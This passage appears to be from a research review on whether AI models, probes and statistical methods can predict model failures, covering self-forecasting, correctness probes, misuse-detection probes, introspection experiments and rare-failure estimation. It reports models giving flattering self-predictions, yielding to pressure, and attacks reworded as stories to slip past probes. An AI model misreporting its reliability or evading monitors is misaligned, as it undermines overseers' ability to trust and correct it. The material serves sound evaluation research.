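| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

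The overconfidence is far too large for the small sample to explain. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have earned a better (lower) Brier score than any of these forecasts. For GPT-5.2 Codex, that constant forecast scores 0.23, while the model's own forecasts scored between 0.31 and 0.40.

The AUROC figures are much less certain. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. However, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the study can't establish that seeing the patch makes the ranking worse. It also can't establish that most of these forecasts beat guessing, because only one of the intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report, 0.51 to 0.76 for Claude after looking for bugs, lies entirely above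 0.5.

One attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser shows how a patch might mislead a reviewer. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as getting the exact name of an internal setting wrong. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Forecasts during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, by which point it was too pessimistic. Its confidence fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so an operator who stopped the attempts Claude doubted would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

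On SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models after every action to estimate their chance of success. Four of the ten were significantly better at ranking their attempts by likelihood of success at the end than at the start. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in attempts that would succeed, but it slowly rose to a similar level in attempts that would fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

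### What looking for bugs changed

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error of all three models, for example from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex. In one task, a failed patch added a book identifier to the list of fields that a search should fetch. In an ordinary review, the reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being right. When told to look for bugs, the reviewer found that a later function would leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

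However, when most attempts fail, subtracting the same amount from every forecast improves calibration without helping anyone find the failures. This happened with GPT-5.2 Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues reduced its calibration error to 0.01 by using the known outcomes to fit a simple correction to its ordinary forecasts. Because its forecasts separate good patches from bad ones so weakly, most of the corrected forecasts must be close to the 35% success rate, like those of the flat forecaster in the first section.

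Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that these two models found some of the faults, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-hunting review also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task.

Asking several models does not easily solve the problem of inaccurate forecasts. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

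### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Training can attack overconfidence directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld. At every step, the agent stated the probability that its current attempt would eventually succeed. It tried each task six times, and the results of those attempts showed how good its probabilities had been. The reward for a stated probability c was:

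1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, so this is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is:

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the agent states, and it is smallest when c equals p. Suppose the true chance is 30%. Stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, stating 0% earns 0.70, and stating 90% earns 0.43. A rule that gives the highest average reward for stating the true chance is called a proper scoring rule. The simpler reward 1 − |c − Y| is not proper. Stating 30% would earn 0.58 on average and stating 0% would earn 0.70, so the agent would do best to state 0% whenever the true chance is below 50%.

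Hathidara trained four versions, each with a small extra term to keep the probabilities spread out or away from 0% and 100%. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed. But in one version, the extra term distorts the forecasts by rewarding answers near 50%. With the weight Hathidara used, the highest-scoring answer when the true chance is 5.7% is about 18%. That version's average answer was 16%.

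Successful attempts accounted for 5.7% of all steps, even though about 20% of attempts succeeded, because failed attempts last longer. Before training, the agent's average answer was 48%. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. An agent that answered 5.7% at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The four trained versions had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

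### Which tasks, or which attempts

To see what else the agent had learned, Hathidara separated three reasons why a confident step might belong to a successful attempt: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the attempt may be short. The number of steps alone predicted success better than any version's stated confidence did, because long attempts usually fail. A fairer test uses only the first three steps, where the step count doesn't help predict success.

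On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control trained only to write its answers in the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Nearly all of this came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. None of the four versions met the criterion Hathidara set in advance for this comparison. The evidence is thin, since only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. But an operator couldn't rely on this agent to report that an attempt at a normally easy task had gone wrong. Its forecasts would be more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person from the start.

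The tests outside ALFWorld provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Hathidara repeated the method in TextWorld, a set of text games, but retrained the agent on those games. The agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, though comparisons with the format-only control couldn't show that the probability reward was responsible. In a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to judge its forecasts. None of these experiments trained an agent in one environment and tested its probabilities in another. The nearest evidence is from Kadavath and colleagues, whose model kept some of its ranking ability on new tasks but often lost its calibration.

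### Asking how a model will behave

A developer might also want to know how often a model will lie under pressure or break a company's rules in situations that are expensive to test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of such behaviour with their actual behaviour. It used nine evaluations and nine models from six labs, and tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, the model answered multiple-choice questions in many school and university subjects, and a user then insisted on a different answer. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, then asked it to predict those rates.

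The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, from its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
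| A different model on it, from the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The general question scored 0.28 and the question about the model itself scored 0.24, a difference small enough to be chance. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. They conclude that models draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them.

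This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behavior to predict. They nearly did on exam questions, where only about 4% of the reliably measured variation in accuracy was specific to a model. In a test where customers pressed an airline's AI agent to break company policy, about 97% was. Self-predictions from the test material reached a correlation of only 0.11 in that test, but it had just seven situations to rank, and the models were given only the start of each conversation.

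Models gave different forecasts when asked about themselves by name than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when shown the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs to be repeated.

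The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. Models asked what they would do often stated a policy, such as never giving in, and so predicted exactly 0%. They were more likely to estimate a frequency when asked how many of 100 AI agents would do it. A developer who can't test a model directly would therefore learn at least as much, and get a less flattering estimate, by asking it about AI agents in general, though measuring a similar model would be better still.

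### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other experiments have found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information the records did not contain.

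There are two main objections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the model could work out internally what it would answer and then read the requested feature off that answer, a process called self-simulation. The forecast would still be valid, but for a single prompt a tester could get the same information by running the model. Lindsey (2026) summarises the other objection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*: models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but does not think it shows that they are aware of their own processing.

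A newer paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict what else the model will do, without training the model to predict itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In every model family, the model's own explanations were more informative, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. This is good evidence of some self-knowledge, but explaining one answer is very different from estimating how often a model will misbehave.

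According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models trained on examples of insecure code can state that their code is insecure, though nobody trained them to describe this general habit. The training made the habit unusually strong and uniform. Blandfort and Pawar asked about ordinary differences between situations, which are smaller and probably much harder to report.

They also tried to teach self-knowledge by repeating Binder and colleagues' training on four models. It worked for single prompts. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its description of its general behaviour and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model computes its next answer while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to a report, but no single computation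 contains how often the model will do something across thousands of different prompts.

Training on measured rates instead of single answers improved the models' predictions of those rates, but not of other kinds of behaviour. It also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. For example, the tendency to answer yes however a question is worded shifted by about 5 percentage points in Gemma and 27 in Llama, so the retrained Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour before training. A developer who trains a model this way has to measure its behaviour again afterwards to check whether its predictions are still accurate.

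## Reading signs of error inside the model

People with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, can look there for signs of error instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from those activations, in this case whether an answer is correct.

### How a probe is built

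A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Building a correctness probe takes four steps:

1. Give the model questions with known answers and record its hidden state at one layer, often at the last token of the answer.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, using a test oracle such as a reference answer or unit tests.
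3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
4. Use separate labelled examples to choose a threshold, and flag any answer that scores below it.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, where h is the hidden state and training finds the weights w and the constant b:

p(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only two, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A hidden state of (1, 0.5) gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being correct. A hidden state of (0.2, 1.1) gives −1.2, which corresponds to 23%. A threshold of 50% therefore flags only the second answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the hidden state.

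### What a probe adds to the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example of information inside a model that doesn't appear in its answers. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, though only half of the conclusions did. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument the probe had not been trained on.

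However, most of this information was available without a probe. The gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap always favoured "yes", so the model always wrote "yes". Moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the logit gap was 0.076 in this model and only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

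Gains were also small in other comparisons. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with a simple score based on the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. On three knowledge benchmarks, the score had a lower AUROC than the model's own output for every model. It beat the output for 11 of the 12 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

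Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined signals available from outside the network, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 when models recalled cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 with one of the models.

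*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why the gains are limited. A model's activations determine whether it refuses a question, so they must encode refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model need not represent. A probe may therefore detect missing knowledge or a muddled calculation, but a falsehood learned in training could look the same to it as a fact.

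### Gnosis

Most of these probes read a single token. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built Gnosis, which reads the whole answer. It works in four steps:

1. Gnosis takes the final layer's hidden state for every token, along with attention maps, which record how strongly the network draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one.
2. It compresses the hidden states to 192 positions and each attention map to a grid of 256 by 256, however long the answer is.
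3. Two small networks summarise the hidden states and the attention maps separately.
4. A third network combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct.

Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters to models that have between 1.7 billion and 20 billion, and leaves their original parameters unchanged. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate version for each model on its answers to about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, which a program marked. For the largest model, this took about 12 hours on two processors and cost $25.

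The tests of Gnosis covered competition maths, new trivia questions and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions in 14 subjects that were not part of its training. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro read each question and answer and gave a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the AUROC of both methods for two of the models.

| Task | Qwen3 4B Instruct, Gnosis | Qwen3 4B Instruct, Gemini | gpt-oss-20B, Gnosis | gpt-oss-20B, Gemini |
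|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gemini beat Gnosis in two of these six comparisons, although Ghasemabadi and Niu say that Gnosis consistently beats large external judges. Gnosis also had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of marked answers from the model it was judging. It is much faster, though, taking about 25 milliseconds per answer, while a judge with 8 billion parameters took almost 2.5 seconds when answers could run to 24,000 tokens.

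Reading the whole answer made errors easier to detect. For Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on maths, compared with 0.86 for a probe that read only the final answer token. Gnosis also beat a simple measure of uncertainty in the model's output by 0.16 on maths and 0.23 on trivia, but by only 0.07 on the unfamiliar questions in MMLU-Pro.

Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but it was nearly as accurate after reading the first 40% of one. An operator could use this to stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model, though nobody knows in advance when an answer is 40% complete. Some of the early signal may reflect the question rather than the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little to comparisons across questions once question difficulty was taken into account,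 though they still helped separate right and wrong answers to the same question.

The tests also left out responses with no valid final answer, which made up 36% of Qwen3 8B's attempts at the maths problems. The results therefore don't show whether Gnosis can predict that kind of failure.

A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B could judge answers from larger models in the same family. On maths answers from Qwen3 4B Thinking, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the 4B model itself. Ghasemabadi and Niu warn that the detector does not work for every model, particularly those with unrelated designs or different writing styles. In a small test in *CHORD* (2026), three other detectors fell to near chance when moved between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models.

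### The probe meets the same shift

A probe, like Kadavath and colleagues' trained forecaster, can become unreliable under the same shift that causes the main model to fail. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured this with two models that wrote programs and then judged, yes or no, whether each program was correct. They compared a probe's prediction of whether the model's verdict was right with the probability that the model gave to its own verdict.

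| Test data | Qwen3-Coder, own probability | Qwen3-Coder, probe | gpt-oss-20B, own probability | gpt-oss-20B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language as in training | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| A different programming language | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Same benchmark as in training (coding puzzles) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| A different benchmark (practical tasks) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

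The probes' AUROC fell by about 0.1 when the programming language changed, but they remained ahead. When the tasks changed, they did slightly worse than guessing. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on the practical tasks scored 0.64 on them, so the hidden states contained a usable signal that the transferred probe missed.

Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, and found six directions. Copying the values along these directions from one program's hidden state to another's usually transferred the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only these directions kept an AUROC of 0.73 in new programming languages. The method gave no reliable advantage for gpt-oss-20B or across benchmarks.

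Much of the probes' success in a new language came from recognising hard problems. They predicted whether programs were correct with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. They are therefore more useful for deciding which problems need extra testing than for choosing the best of several programs.

A probe can also learn the model's own judgement of an answer instead of whether the answer is right, because the two usually agree in the training data. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where they conflicted. Scores fitted to correct and incorrect answers often ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected. Lu then separated the judgement signal from the correctness signal and tested whether each transferred between maths questions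 and questions about film actors. The judgement signal transferred in all four models, while the correctness signal scored below chance. Lu selected confident disagreements, so the study doesn't show how common they are, but confident errors are where users most need a separate warning.

Smaller changes to the input can harm a probe less. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe still predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, by an average of 0.10, when the vocabulary, surrounding text or amount of interfering material changed. The paper also uses a probe to steer corrections.

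### Longer inputs and several turns

Google DeepMind tested similar changes while developing probes for its Gemini models that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These probes detect misuse rather than errors, so the study is relevant here only as evidence of how a shift affects probes.

The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts. The researchers chose each threshold on separate short prompts, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They then tested the probes on prompts that included some about 900,000 tokens long. The table gives error rates for several probe designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts itself.

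| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, using only the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
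| Highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging the token scores fails because a long prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 2, but in one of 900,000 it is almost −1. Using only the highest scores avoids this, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The design that performed best in the researchers' comparisons takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, did about as well.

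Training on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources. The window design still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate for short ones, even though the training data included conversations. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to evade detection.

Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide. This arrangement can't help when a shift in the inputs makes the probe confidently wrong, because those cases never reach the second model.

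### Whether a model can read its own states

A model that could report on its own activations might not need a separate probe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this ability by changing a model's activations directly. Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

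With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It noticed the concept before writing the word, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

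In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to call the word intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say, and that altering them can make this judgment wrong.

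These results show that the model has limited and unreliable access to some of its current internal states. It missed most injections. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models could notice an injection but often named the wrong concept, commonly "apple".

To predict a failure, the model would instead have to compare what it is about to do with the right answer, which its activations may not contain. Lindsey's injected patterns were also out of place in the model's normal processing, whereas a mistaken rule can be part of it. A model that had learned that every fourth year is a leap year could accurately report that it was using that rule for 2100 and still have no sign that the answer was wrong.

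## Forecasting rare failures before release

A probe evaluates one answer at a time. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how often it will fail across all its future answers, but the worst failures may be too rare to show up in any test.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a system fails independently with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

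After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate just below that bound would mean almost a million failures daily. Showing that fewer than one query in a billion fails would require three billion trials without a failure.

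The NATS program's record of 15 million flight plans put its failure rate below one in 5 million. At roughly 3 million plans a year, that still allowed for up to three failures in the next five years.

A test also can't show which of two models is safer if neither fails. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything about them through its running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test instead. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and retrained models typically produce no failures, so both get the same upper bound on their failure rate, 0.15%. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to confirm that the training had made failures rarer.

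### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful discards information about how close the model came to giving a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They got at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took a single answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word, and to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

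Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast larger ones. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces a given behaviour when someone samples the model's answer. Because p can vary over many orders of magnitude, they convert it into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

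log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S is 1/n at that score, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, which gives:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the formula with log n − b, but the minus sign appears to be a slip. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a plus sign.

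For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through those two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability reached | −log p | ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.82 | −2.63 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 | measured |
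| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.14 | −1.81 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.09 | −1.41 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by 1.5. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries, and probably seen no failures, could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about once in 60 attempts. (With the minus sign, the forecast would be 99.6%.)

The same line also gives the share of queries whose probability of failure is above any chosen level, and the chance of at least one failure overall. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

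### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. For most tests, they used the probability that the target model would write one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

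The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for such forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

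The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. A single forecast could be badly wrong, and the method as published gives no margin of error.

In a smaller test that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and left out substances for which the model already readily complied. No test had a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test set, so forecasting from thousands of queries to billions remains an extrapolation.

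Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast can fail because it assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores. If one of these kinds is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test set, the line describes only the other kinds and the forecast will probably be too low.

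They found this pattern of underestimates with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues generated their queries about each substance by giving one model the same instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts. The 34% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the method would underestimate risk in practice.

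To reduce forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model instead of changing the forecasting method. They train it so that a forecast from a small test set matches the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training, applied to the toxic prompts, cut the error by a factor of 3.2. When they left out a safeguard, training in the password game made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to more than 50%. Developers who use this method therefore need to measure the risk as well as the forecast error.

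### Making rare failures common

Forecasts like these need accurate values of p, and measuring a very small p by repeated sampling is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often. It then gives each failure a weight, which is the original model's probability of producing that answer divided by the altered model's:

estimated p = (sum of the weights of all failures) / (number of answers sampled)

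Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 answers, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those failures. Each failure then gets a weight of 1/10,000, and the weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 for the original model. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would contain no failures about 99% of the time.

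Wu and Hilton had earlier applied the same idea to inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three very small language models and chose output words that would appear for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs for each type of text. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these words even once.

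Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the chosen word more likely, gave the best estimates. The alternative, fitting a distribution to the model's logits on ordinary inputs and extending it to the rare cases, was less accurate but still better than random sampling. It also doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods of this kind because the range of possible inputs is too large to search thoroughly.

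Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding to the activations a pattern that makes refusal less likely. Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples, direct sampling would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one such failure.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testing one version of a question is therefore a poor way to predict how the model will respond when many users ask it in their own words.

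To forecast the risk from queries they had not measured, Angell and colleagues used the share F(τ) of test queries with an elicitation probability no higher than τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 0.1% of test queries are above 10%, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above 10% is 63%. The forecasts closely matched the results on the remaining queries. But the researchers had randomly divided 7,725 rewritten versions of 309 questions, so nearly every question would have had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than handling new kinds of question.

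### Estimating a failure that training suppressed

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, uses the difference between a model before and after safety training. For each possible next token, they calculate:

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values push the model further from what training taught it, so the failure becomes more common. In the example with secret tokens, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed when α was 4.5.

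The researchers then use the probabilities of the tokens in those 124 failures to work out how quickly the failure rate changes with α, and extend that trend back to −1 to estimate the trained model's failure rate. They also make a separate estimate by importance sampling from the same attempts. They choose the starting value of α by looking at how far the model's outputs have moved from the original's, which doesn't require checking any answers for failures.

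Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates the researchers had measured directly. The method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 checked attempts. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, had used a similar mixture of a model and a less safe variant.

ALE requires access to both versions of the model and a reliable way to recognise the failure. It only measures how often a specified failure occurs on specified prompts, so it can't reveal a failure nobody has thought of. Importance sampling estimates were sometimes far off when a programming task could go wrong in several ways, because the altered model did not always produce all of them.

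### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from what users actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
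3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another model to count each known kind, and treat the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools.

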